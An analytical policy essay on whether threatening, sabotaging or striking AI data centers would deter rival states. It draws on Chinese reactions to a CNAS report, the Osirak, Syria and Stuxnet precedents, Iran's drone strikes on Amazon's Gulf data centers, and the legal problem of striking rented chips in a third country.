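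Allies mainly affect *C*, the cost of striking. In 1986 France and Spain refused to let American bombers based in Britain cross their territory to attack Libya, but the United States still carried out the attack, flying about 1,300 extra miles each way.

### The reaction to the CNAS report

The closest case so far is the reaction to the CNAS discussion of strikes in September 2026. Guancha, a nationalist news site in Shanghai, called the idea "reckless in the extreme" and objected to using a hypothetical technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. It also argued that competition in technology is no reason to declare war.

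The word "reckless" came from William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, who used it to describe strikes based on how Chinese data centers might be used in the future. He also warned that such strikes could start a war between two nuclear-armed countries. His criticism was useful to Chinese media because it came from an American and was therefore hard to dismiss as propaganda from Beijing.

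Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai, attacked the comparison with nuclear weapons. Kankan News quotes Peng as saying that AGI will be a foundation for almost all future technology, much like the internet, which nobody calls a weapon. This is the simplest form of the argument from peaceful use, and it does not address the worry that a foundation for all technology would also be a foundation for weapons.

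Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run tabloid Global Times, went much further. He argued that China should treat a strike on its data centers as a declaration of war and respond by hitting American bases and American-owned data centers in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets in the United States. He suggested putting conventional warheads on intercontinental missiles, which he thought China could easily afford at a few hundred million yuan each. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible.

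Hu's argument also relies on deterrence. He thinks the United States might risk a strike if it could reach the data centers and expected no military reply, so China should make a reply certain. In the model, if Washington sees a 10% chance of retaliation that would do it 100 units of harm, *C* rises from 5 to 15, and the *p* needed to justify a strike rises from 10% to 30%. Hu insisted that he did not want a war and that firmness would help prevent one.

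His plan would also lose China some sympathy. American-owned data centers in the Asia-Pacific are in countries such as Japan and Singapore, so China would be attacking those countries. American officers who saw a long-range missile approaching also could not be sure that its warhead was conventional.

In Taiwanese coverage, the victim can quickly start to look like an aggressor. 三立新聞網's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土*, from a Taiwanese television news site, opens its headline with the think tank's proposal but then calls Hu a Chinese Communist "wolf warrior" who threatens the American homeland with missiles. 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026) is more even-handed. It treats a misjudgment by either country as the main danger, and notes that it is odd to discuss military intervention while the two governments are arranging talks on AI safety. Taiwan has its own reasons to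 fear Chinese missiles, so its press is a poor guide to opinion in Brazil or Indonesia.

### What Beijing said officially

Hu, writing as a retired journalist, remarked that officials would not discuss such scenarios in public. The Chinese government seems to have left most of the response to the CNAS report to commentators. Its own statements on AI that month were fairly mild and dealt with other subjects.

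On September 9 a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about an American advisory accusing six Chinese companies of "distillation", or training their models on the output of American ones. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) attributes the advisory to the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, asked Washington to stop making unfounded accusations and called for the two countries to cooperate on AI, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Five days later, according to Xinhua, another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered a question about American technology executives, one of whom had described a Chinese lead in AI as a danger to American security. Guo said that spreading "threat narratives" about AI was in nobody's interest.

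Xi Jinping was in the United States on a state visit when China's Defense Ministry held its monthly press conference on September 24. The ministry's spokesperson said that China wanted stable military relations, according to the ministry's transcript, 国防部网's *2026年9月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026). A reporter asked about an American think tank's report, but that report was about Taiwan. Two days later, the Foreign Ministry responded to the American government's new practice of saying "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua quotes the ministry as saying that China respected the American wording and hoped for more discussion.

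Beijing probably had more to gain from the summit than from a quarrel with a think tank. Its response was sharper in March, when reporters asked about Pentagon plans to use AI to find weaknesses in other countries' networks. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accused the United States of preparing attacks on Chinese critical infrastructure and promised to protect that infrastructure "with all measures necessary". An official American threat against data centers would presumably draw a response closer to the one in March.

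Such a threat would fit the message China already has for undecided states. When The Paper asked in August about reports that Washington would tell its AI partners not to join competing initiatives, China's Foreign Ministry said it opposed dividing countries into blocs. In September, spokesperson Mao Ning said that China "never pulls up the ladder" and supplies poorer countries with affordable technology, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026). An American threat to bomb a data center would strongly support any government's effort to portray the United States as denying AI to everyone else.

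Chinese media have been less protective of American-owned data centers. In August 2026 China News Service, a state news agency, described new Iranian missile attacks on two Amazon sites in Bahrain. The article did not condemn the attacks, and it reported the view that Iran had found its enemy's vital spot, since the American military depends on such sites. It also mentioned that American and Israeli forces had hit a bank's data center in Tehran in March. The cases differ, because Iran was at war and claimed that the Amazon sites had military uses. But Chinese data centers may have military uses too, so the more willingly China accepts this argument, the harder it will be for China to object when someone uses it against Chinese sites.

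### What Iraq gained from Resolution 487

The government of Iraq did about as well at the United Nations as any victim could hope to. On June 19, 1981, twelve days after Israel destroyed Osirak, all 15 members of the Security Council voted for Resolution 487, including the United States. The resolution:

- strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter
- called on Israel to refrain from "any such acts or threats thereof"
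- recognized Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear program
- called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to international inspection
- declared that Iraq was entitled to appropriate redress

The resolution contained no sanctions, which the United States would have vetoed. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, had negotiated the text with Iraq's foreign minister. The United States held back deliveries of F-16s to Israel for about two months. Israel never paid Iraq for the reactor and still has not opened its own reactor at Dimona to inspectors. Israel also bombed Syria's reactor in 2007.

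In 1982 the IAEA's general conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. The United States walked out and suspended its payments to the agency until the next year, so the attempt to punish Israel mostly hurt the agency. American opinion of Israel's 1981 raid on the reactor improved with time. After the 1991 Gulf War, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney gave the Israeli general who had commanded the air force during the raid a satellite photograph of the ruined reactor, with a note thanking him for making the war easier.

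Iraq's standing as an injured party within the NPT also gave it some cover for its later work on a bomb, but Reiter's and Braut-Hegghammer's accounts suggest that this cover came more from weak inspections than from the resolution.

A government that hides a project cannot seek sympathy for an attack on it without giving up the secret. After Israel attacked its reactor, Syria protested that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace, but it could hardly demand redress for a reactor it denied having. Arab governments said almost nothing, and North Korea was one of the few countries to condemn the attack.

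### Who supported Iran?

Many governments condemned the attacks on Iran in June 2025, but some of them did little in response, and other governments quietly or openly approved. Jordan condemned Israel's attack and shot down Iranian drones that crossed its airspace. India kept its distance from a statement criticizing Israel by the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, to which it belongs. In July, India and the other BRICS countries condemned the strikes on Iran without naming who had carried them out. Among America's allies, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that Israel was doing the "dirty work" for everyone, and the G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself.

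Formal votes are a better test than statements, because they have consequences.

| Date in 2025 | Body | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | IAEA board | Find Iran in breach of its inspection agreement | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| September 19 | Security Council | Keep UN sanctions on Iran lifted | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| September 26 | Security Council | Delay the return of sanctions by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 |
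| November 20 | IAEA board | Demand information on Iran's uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 |

The board's votes before and after the bombing are almost identical. Its membership changed in between, so some countries may have changed their minds, but there was clearly no broad increase in sympathy for Iran. The Security Council votes were worse for Iran. Britain, France and Germany started the process of restoring sanctions in August, two months after the bombing, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. In September Iran also proposed that the IAEA's general conference condemn attacks on nuclear sites, but withdrew the proposal before a vote.

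China took Iran's side again in 2026. In March its Defense Ministry opposed strikes on Iran that violated international law, CGTN (2026) reported. ANI's *China condemns US strikes on Iran's civilian infrastructure* (2026) reports that in April, after American aircraft destroyed a civilian bridge, the Foreign Ministry called the whole American and Israeli campaign a violation of international law. China News Service reported that the United States was still bombing Iranian transport, power and desalination facilities in July.

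Iran's government gained more from its status as a victim at home than abroad. On June 25, 2025, parliament voted 221 to 0 to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. Many Iranian politicians blamed the attack on the agency's finding of a breach. Outsiders could object, but they could not easily make inspectors safe or force Iran to readmit them. As a result, Iran escaped some scrutiny but also faced renewed sanctions and, later, a second attack.

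China would probably attract more support than Iran did. It has not broken an agreement on AI, because none exists, and it is a leading trading partner of most countries. It could veto any Security Council resolution against it, but the United States could also veto anything like Resolution 487. A country that built a data center in defiance of a ban agreed by all the great powers would be much more isolated than China, and might attract less support than Iran did.

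### Can a threat alone make things worse?

A threat meant to frighten people can also make them angry and less willing to give way. Allan Dafoe, Samuel Liu, Brian O'Keefe and Jessica Chen Weiss published a study of this in 2022, using survey experiments in China about incidents in its maritime disputes. Their results support the idea that a foreign provocation can increase the public's resolve.

An angry public does not necessarily force a government to fight. In 2019 Weiss and Dafoe published two other experiments in China, one using an imaginary crisis and the other reminding people of real events. People disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force. But they responded well to vague tough talk, even when nothing followed, and to reminders of past injustice by foreign powers. This suggests that Beijing could denounce an American threat, benefit from doing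 so and still avoid a war, as long as it promised nothing as specific as what Hu recommends. The experiments concerned territory, though, and people may care less about a company's computers.

The history of nuclear programs suggests that threats without strikes can speed up a program. Mao Zedong decided to build a bomb in January 1955, after American hints of nuclear attack in the Korean War and during a crisis over Taiwan. In *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), John Wilson Lewis and Xue Litai connect the decision to those threats. From 1964 China moved much of its heavy industry into the interior for fear of attack, and began an underground plutonium plant at Fuling that it never finished. In 1969 Soviet officials hinted that they might strike Chinese nuclear sites. China agreed to border talks but carried out two nuclear tests that September.

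In 2009, Iran disclosed the Fordow enrichment plant, located under a mountain near Qom. It told the IAEA that threats of military attack had grown, that its plant at Natanz was among the targets, and that it had therefore wanted a protected backup. Iran had an obvious interest in blaming others for its secrecy, but building under a mountain makes its explanation believable.

Threatened states have also stopped weapons programs. American intelligence judged in 2007 that Iran had stopped its organized weapons program because of international pressure in 2003, a few months after American troops occupied Iraq. Libya gave up its weapons program in December 2003, although it had been seeking a deal with Washington for years. In both cases the threat came with other pressures and some prospect of better relations.

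A threat might speed up AI less than it sped up China's bomb, because the leading companies are already spending as fast as they can. It could still persuade a government to take over commercial projects, classify them or move them underground, any of which would leave a rival knowing less about them. There is no visible sign that the CNAS report had this effect. About a week after it appeared, 愛傳媒 reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to add 5 to 6 gigawatts of computing in Inner Mongolia, which would be very hard to hide. But ByteDance must have made such plans well before the report appeared, and a think tank's suggestion is a weak threat. If the Pentagon made the same threat, China's first response might be to build more nuclear warheads, which Hu already wants it to do for this reason.

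## Can covert sabotage replace open force?

Hu Xijin could call for missile strikes on American targets because the CNAS report on attacking Chinese data centers was public. If a Chinese training run had failed and nobody had claimed responsibility, he would have had much less to write about.

Covert sabotage, the lower half of MAIM's escalation ladder, is attractive because it usually does less damage than bombing and may kill nobody. It also spares the target's leaders a public humiliation. And a government that denies an attack does less harm to the norm against bombing civilian industry, because it isn't claiming a right to do so.

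### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

During the Korean War, the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to fly aircraft and shoot down enemy planes. American intelligence soon noticed, but according to Lawfare, the United States kept the secret for about half a century.

The political scientist Austin Carson argues in the 2018 book *Secret Wars* that both sides colluded because they feared a bigger war. *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020) introduces a forum on the book. If American voters had known that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, they might have demanded retaliation, which would have put pressure on Soviet leaders to respond. By taking trouble to hide its pilots, Moscow also showed Washington that it wanted to keep the war limited. A government can send that message even with a denial that almost everyone knows is false.

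Carson's theory explains 12 of the 16 interventions in the book, but they all took place in wars already under way. Peacetime sabotage of a company may be different. John Schuessler, a reviewer, thinks rivals collude only when they can accept losing, and would not expect them to in a war over Taiwan. This is a problem for MAIM, which assumes that the loser of an AI race could lose everything. Another reviewer, Jessica Weeks, points out that an elected leader who hides a conflict may look passive, or dishonest if the story leaks. Carson replies that leaders can reassure hawkish legislators in closed briefings.

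### Seven months of silence

Israel's 2007 attack on the Syrian reactor was an air strike, but Israel and Syria both treated it as a secret. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012) reconstructs the planning from interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials. Psychologists advising the Israeli military thought Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, might not retaliate if Israel did not publicly claim the strike. He would then have what Israeli officials called a "zone of denial", in which he could keep denying that the reactor existed.

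Israel asked Egypt and Jordan not to comment. Syria's news agency announced that air defenses had driven the Israeli aircraft away, and three weeks later Assad told the BBC that the aircraft had hit an unused military building. Syria did not strike back, and the following February it began indirect peace talks with Israel. Vice President Dick Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's role in building the reactor, but Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, who wanted to protect talks with North Korea, argued successfully for silence.

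The United States disclosed its evidence in April 2008, more than seven months after the strike. Most governments still said little, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel’s Airstrike on Syria’s Reactor*, so they had reasons for keeping quiet besides a lack of information.

Israel kept silent about its 2007 bombing in Syria mainly to prevent retaliation. When Israel officially confirmed the strike in 2018, its military chief, Gadi Eisenkot, described the strike as a message to Israel's enemies, according to DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007* (2018). But the governments Israel most wanted to deter had known or guessed the truth for years. An attack can therefore deter other governments while both sides hide it from the public.

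The owner of a large AI campus would find it much harder to deny an attack. Hardly anyone knew about Assad's reactor, whereas the biggest data centers are on public maps and their customers would notice if they stopped working. Makovsky contrasts Syria with Iran, because people had openly debated a strike on Iran for years. People have also openly debated attacks on data centers since MAIM's publication, so any unexplained fire at one would immediately raise suspicion.

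### What Stuxnet achieved

The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an enrichment plant that Iran described as civilian. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it. Its makers wanted to slow Iran's enrichment without a war, and preferred that Iranian engineers blame their own equipment for the damage.

The Christian Science Monitor reported that Natanz had 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009 and that Iran had withdrawn about 1,000 of them by February 2010. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) thought the Stuxnet worm could explain the loss. But this model of centrifuge often broke anyway, so it was hard to measure how much of the damage the worm caused.

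Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program vary widely. In 2012 the New York Times reported that officials in the Obama administration put the delay at 18 months to two years. A more modest 2011 assessment by Albright and colleagues found that Stuxnet had "rattled" the Iranians and slowed the plant's expansion, but had not stopped enriched uranium from piling up, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). Iran Times reported that the assessment also noted Iran might have had enough material for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in total, in which case losing 1,000 mattered.

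Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of Stuxnet's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argued that the worm may even have helped Iran. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* explains that it may have helped because Iran learned to protect its plants better, while other countries wrongly believed its program had suffered a major setback.

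Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. Stuxnet did no lasting damage to production, but nobody knows how fast the stock would have grown without it.

Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in June 2010, after it had spread to computers in many countries. That November, Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that enemies had caused trouble with a limited number of centrifuges. *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, considers the admission out of character for such a secretive government. Iran then installed more centrifuges. It did not openly retaliate with military force, though American officials blamed it for cyberattacks on American banks in 2012. Stuxnet thus probably delayed Iran's uranium enrichment somewhat without starting a war, but it did not persuade Iran to stop.

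### Can a hidden attack deter?

A threat cannot deter people who do not know about it. While Iran's engineers were blaming faulty centrifuges, Stuxnet gave Iran's leaders no reason to reconsider their policy.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution. A developer that expects someone to wreck its project may give up without knowing who. This is right as far as it goes, but the developer also has to believe that giving up would make it safer. The earlier condition, *q* × *H* > *B*, assumed that obeying would bring the risk of attack down to zero. If a developer that obeys still faces a chance *r* of sabotage, it will stop only when

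(*q* − *r*) × *H* > *B*

If *H* is 10 and *B* is 3, a 50% chance of sabotage for forbidden projects and a 10% chance for permitted ones is enough to deter the developer, because 0.4 × 10 is 4, which is more than *B*. If the chance for permitted projects is 40%, the product falls to 1 and the developer continues the forbidden project. Unexplained sabotage is likely to have this problem, because the developer has to guess which projects are safe.

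A private warning could tell the rival's government which projects are at risk without provoking its public. But it is easy to bluff in private, and a warning gives the target time to prepare. Israel worried about giving Syria that time in 2007, when President Bush proposed an ultimatum over Syria's reactor. Elliott Abrams, one of Bush's advisers, later asked what would have stopped Assad from putting a kindergarten near the reactor once he knew others had found it. A warning that covers a type of project, without naming a site or date, would reveal less.

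States might also communicate through a pattern of attacks. *Covert Communication* (Carson and Yarhi-Milo, 2017) studied secret Soviet and American involvement in Angola and Afghanistan and found that each side noticed the other's actions and used them to judge its resolve. The signals were believable because the operations cost unrecoverable money, risked a wider conflict and exposed leaders to trouble at home.

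O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, finds this persuasive but notes that open action usually takes more resources and carries more risk, so a rival might read secrecy as weakness. O'Rourke counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and only six overt ones. In most of these cases, the United States acted secretly because it did not care enough to send troops. O'Rourke also asks how a target knows that a covert act is meant as a signal. This is a bigger problem for sabotage of data centers than it was in Angola, where both sides could see the weapons arriving.

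A state could instead reveal a capability without using it. Delaney suggests that China might tamper with an American model, or merely say it had, and leave the United States afraid to trust the model with sensitive military work. Even a false claim could make engineers spend months checking the model. But developers would learn to ignore such claims if every rival made them, and a claim backed by proof would help the developer repair the weakness. A government in a hurry might use the model anyway.

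Of these options, a private warning followed by limited sabotage that the target can recognize seems the most promising. The operation would be hidden from the public but not from the rival government, so the attacker would have to give up deniability toward the government most able to retaliate.

### When something breaks by itself

Large training runs fail often. While training one of its Llama 3 models in 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them caused by faulty hardware. Once governments have talked about sabotage, each serious failure may look like an attack.

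Suppose one in 50 serious failures is sabotage, and investigators recognize 90% of the sabotage but also wrongly suspect it in 5% of ordinary failures. Out of 1,000 failures, they would correctly identify 18 cases of sabotage and raise 49 false alarms. A government that retaliated every time investigators suspected sabotage would be wrong nearly three times out of four.

In a famous precedent, the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbor in 1898, killing more than 260 people. A naval inquiry blamed a mine, and public anger at Spain helped start a war two months later. A 1976 study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that a fire in one of the ship's coal bunkers probably caused the explosion, though historians still disagree.

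Wildeford and Delaney warn that AI could make it easier to imitate another country's coding style and methods. A third country that wanted to slow down both leading countries might therefore sabotage one and let it blame the other. A government deciding whether to retaliate still has to know whom to blame, even if deterrence can work without attribution, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue.

### How much time would sabotage buy?

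Hendrycks and Khoja hope sabotage can delay superintelligence for some years, until governments can set up a more stable system with inspections. They do not expect it to prevent superintelligence forever. They also argue that a developer determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would work reliably enough, because the owner could rebuild or move the training elsewhere. They also think fear of retaliation could deter a state that was unsure of success. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have.

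Hardware losses also matter less when a country is adding chips quickly. Suppose its stock doubles every nine months and an attack destroys a share *d* of its current chips. If new chips keep arriving on schedule, the delay in reaching *m* times the original stock is 9 × log₂(1 + *d*/*m*) months.

| Share of chips destroyed | Delay in regaining the original stock | Delay in reaching four times that stock |
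|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.4 months | 0.4 months |
| 50% | 5.3 months | 1.5 months |
| 90% | 8.3 months | 2.6 months |

Investors frightened by an attack might not pay for the new chips, which would lengthen the delay. But a government could give the surviving chips to its leading developer. In a 2026 simulation of open military attacks on American and Chinese AI computing, this could undo much of the damage, and in some milder scenarios the leading developer ended up with more computing power than it would have had without the attack.

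In the simulation, extensive attacks would probably cause a delay of roughly one to five years, but no attack in the last year before superintelligence gained more than three. An extensive attack would involve several dozen targets and would be much harder for China to carry out than for the United States. The simulation covered only physical attacks on computing, so covert sabotage of other parts of a project might cause more or less delay. But nobody could pass off dozens of attacks as accidents, and a campaign small enough to deny would presumably destroy far fewer chips.

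A short delay might still matter to someone trying to preserve a balance of power. If the United States is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by four, its lead shrinks to two months. If the United States then delays China by four months, the lead returns to six and both countries have slowed down. That would satisfy someone who wants more time for safety research, but not a Chinese government trying to catch up.

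A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that stealing a rival's model is also a form of sabotage because it narrows the rival's lead. Theft is easier to hide than a fire and needn't break anything. But it leaves two countries with a model that either might lose control of, so it doesn't address loss of control, the other half of MAIM's dilemma.

If each attack delayed a rival by six weeks, it would take 17 successful attacks to hold it back for about two years. Stuxnet suggests that the first attack is the easiest, because the victim then improves its defenses. The delays would be even shorter if countries made their AI industries more resilient, as Frelinger and Mueller recommend for the United States. Attacks that the rival mistook for bad luck would not deter it, and if it recognized them as sabotage, the attacker would have to expect retaliation.

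## What changes when the computers are privately owned or abroad?

Retaliation for an attack on a data center could come from a government that had nothing to do with the model being trained there. The company training the model and the owner of the building may come from different countries, and the building may stand in a third. A missile would harm the company, the owner and the host country. The closest real case is Iran's attacks on Amazon's Gulf data centers in 2026. Because Iran was at war and was not trying to stop a training run, the attacks are weak evidence about peacetime threats against AI projects, though they are much better evidence about who gets hurt when a data center is hit.

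### The attacks in the Gulf

On March 1, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near an Amazon site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026).

Amazon divides each cloud region into zones so that customers' services can keep running if one fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that about 60 Amazon services failed or faltered. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank had trouble with its mobile app and call center. EnterpriseAM, a news outlet that reported the bank's problems, lost its website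 for more than a day.

Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guard had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Amazon declined to comment on Iran's explanation, according to Kahn (2026). Just Security found no public evidence that any army was using the three sites, and notes that the Pentagon normally requires its cloud contractors to keep Pentagon data in the United States or on Pentagon premises.

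RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes Iran's broader aims of hurting America's Gulf allies, using up their air defenses and damaging the American economy. Data centers were a minor part of Iran's campaign. ACLED, which maps conflicts, found that Iran mostly attacked energy sites in Bahrain and Saudi Arabia, and energy sites and airports in Kuwait.

The host states complained to the United Nations, with Bahrain writing to the Security Council on February 28 on behalf of the Gulf states. The Council adopted *Resolution 2817 (2026)* on March 11. It condemned Iran's attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan, demanded that the attacks stop, and reaffirmed those countries' right to defend themselves, according to Arab News' *UN Security Council adopts resolution demanding end to Iran strikes*.

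On March 31 the Guard threatened 18 companies by name, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Oracle, Boeing and the Emirati AI company G42, but not Amazon. (The Modern War Institute includes Amazon and dates the list after the damage to Oracle, but reports from the time contradict both claims.) The Guard called American technology companies "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets", IntelliNews reported. A White House official replied that the American military was ready to stop any attack and that Iranian missile and drone attacks had already fallen by 90%, according to Bose. Intel, the first of the 18 to respond publicly, said it was taking steps to protect its workers, according to Free Press Journal's *Intel Responds To Iran Threat To US Tech Firms* (2026).

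On April 1, Bahrain reported a fire at a company's site. Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai* identifies the company hit in Bahrain as Batelco, an Amazon partner. On April 2, the Guard claimed to have hit Amazon in Bahrain and an Oracle data center in Dubai. The Jerusalem Post reported that Dubai's government denied the Oracle claim. According to Lokmat Times' *Iran Attack*, the government said two days later that debris from an intercepted projectile had fallen on the front of an Oracle building and injured no one. The reported attack on Oracle may therefore have damaged only the building's facade.

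In July, Iran claimed further strikes on Amazon in Bahrain. It described one as a response to the American bombing of an unfinished nuclear power plant, according to *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* in Tom's Hardware. By then Amazon had moved its customers elsewhere, and the strikes had no apparent effect on its services.

In September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of its UAE zones. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that the Bahrain region was still offline, but that most customers had resumed work in other regions. Even with record revenue in its cloud business, Amazon had not been able to undo the damage from a few drones in six months.

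### A threat to a company or to its government

On April 2 the Guard warned that American companies "will be punished much more severely" if attacks on Iran continued, according to IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). None of those companies could order the American air force to stop. They could evacuate staff, leave the region or lobby Washington, but lobbying would at best end the war slowly.

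Iran also reportedly threatened to hit Stargate, an AI data center in the UAE, if the United States bombed Iran's electricity grid (The Washington Times, 2026). That threat was at least addressed to the government that would decide whether to bomb the grid. But most of the harm would have fallen on Stargate's investors and the UAE, and American aircraft were bombing Iranian power facilities by July.

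If the demand is to stop a training run, it makes more sense to address it to the company. Its managers can stop the run within minutes and have no voters to face afterward. However, they may ignore much of the danger. In the units of the earlier model, suppose a strike would do 10 units of harm, 4 to the company and 6 to the rest of its country. If everyone puts the chance of a strike at 40%, the company expects to lose 1.6, so it will carry on if the AI model is worth 2 to it. But the country as a whole expects to lose 4 for a project worth perhaps 3, so the government would have to make the company stop.

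Not every government can do that quickly. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to keep a labor dispute from halting production. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Congress could give a president power to halt a training run, but a rival's deadline might pass before it did. China's government has fewer such constraints. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's public share sale two days before trading was due to start.

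China could therefore comply with a threat more easily, and would have more trouble convincing anyone that it couldn't. An American president might lack the power to comply, but officials in Beijing would find it hard to know whether that was true or an excuse.

### When a state answers for a company

A state is not normally legally responsible for what private companies do. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility make an exception if the company exercises governmental powers under the state's law, or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A state also becomes responsible if it later adopts the conduct as its own.

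A government is not legally responsible for a private group's actions just because it funds or encourages them. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not hold it responsible for the rebels' own abuses because it had not been shown to have effective control of the operations in which they occurred. By this standard, a government that subsidizes an AI company is not responsible for each of the company's training runs, but it probably is if its defense ministry orders a model and directs the training.

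Even then, the state has done nothing wrong unless the conduct breaks one of its obligations, and no treaty limits training runs. A frightened neighbor's most promising argument is that every state has a duty to keep its territory from being used to harm others. The classic case concerned a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941, an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible and ordered controls on the smelter's emissions.

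The Trail case offers limited support to a state that fears a training run, because the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of serious injury, and a training run has injured nobody. In 2001 the Commission also drafted articles on lawful activities that only risk serious harm across a border. Those would require a state to take precautions and consult its neighbors, which is close to what people worried about AI want. But they cover only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences, so it is doubtful that they would apply to the later misuse of a model.

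A government that failed in such a duty would have to end the breach and make reparation for any injury. Its neighbors could respond with countermeasures, such as suspending trade commitments, but the Commission's articles do not allow them to use force. Some governments claim a right to use force in a state that is "unwilling or unable" to stop an armed group there. The United States relied on this argument when it bombed Islamic State in Syria. Many governments reject the argument, and it applies only when the group has attacked someone or is about to.

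### Rented chips in Southeast Asia

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model on rented chips in Johor, Malaysia. A Malaysian company owns the data center, and the other tenants include a bank, a hospital group and a university. The United States concludes that the model could give China a decisive advantage, and considers bombing the building. The setting is realistic, because the Modern War Institute describes Johor as a growing hub where American and Chinese firms both invest.

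| Party | What it would lose | How it could lawfully respond | Could it stop the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Lives, and control over its own territory | Self-defense, requests for help, the Security Council | Yes, by ordering the owner to act |
| Data center owner | The building, chips and customers | Lawsuits and insurance claims | Yes, by switching off the machines |
| Other tenants | Services and possibly data | Contract claims and help from their governments | No |
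| Chinese company | Time, and perhaps a half-trained model | Contract claims | Yes, but it could also move the run |
| China | Part of its companies' computing | Protests and sanctions, or force if Malaysia asked for help | Yes, by ordering the company to stop |

The Chinese company would lose less than almost anyone else, since it doesn't own the chips and may keep copies of the model elsewhere. Malaysia, which has no part in the dispute, would be the main victim. Using force on its territory without its consent would violate its sovereignty no matter who had rented the machines.

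China would have a weaker legal claim, because losing rented computers abroad is not normally an armed attack on China. If Malaysia asked for help, however, China and other countries could lawfully join in its defense. The Five Power Defence Arrangements of 1971 require Britain, Australia and New Zealand, three of the United States' closest partners, to consult Malaysia and Singapore about how to respond to an attack on either country, even if the attacker is the United States.

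Foreign investors might even sue Malaysia. Lawfare advises technology companies in conflict zones to check their protection under investment treaties, which often oblige a host state to protect foreign property. In 1990 a tribunal ordered Sri Lanka to compensate a Hong Kong company for a shrimp farm destroyed during a government operation against rebels, because Sri Lanka had not taken reasonable precautions. Malaysia would be much harder to blame for failing to stop an American missile, but it might still have to defend the case.

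A threat against Malaysia could work well. If the tenant is worth 0.5 units to Malaysia and a strike would do 10 units of harm, Malaysia should evict the tenant as soon as it sees more than a 5% chance of a strike. But the United States could probably get the same result by asking, or by refusing to let the data center's owner buy more American chips. While these peaceful means are available, a strike would fail the legal requirement of necessity. Once evicted, the Chinese company could also rent chips in another country the following week.

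A strike would achieve so little that it would be hard to justify even if it did little harm. In the earlier example, a strike was worthwhile if the chance of the feared loss was above 10%. Bombing Malaysia might do 2 units of harm instead of 5, because Malaysia has no nuclear weapons. But if the company can easily move its work, the strike might remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, and it would be worthwhile only if the chance of the loss was above 20%.

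A run spread over several countries would make this worse. UNIDIR warns that a country at war might feel compelled to attack computing in several neutral states to cut off one enemy, which would widen the war.

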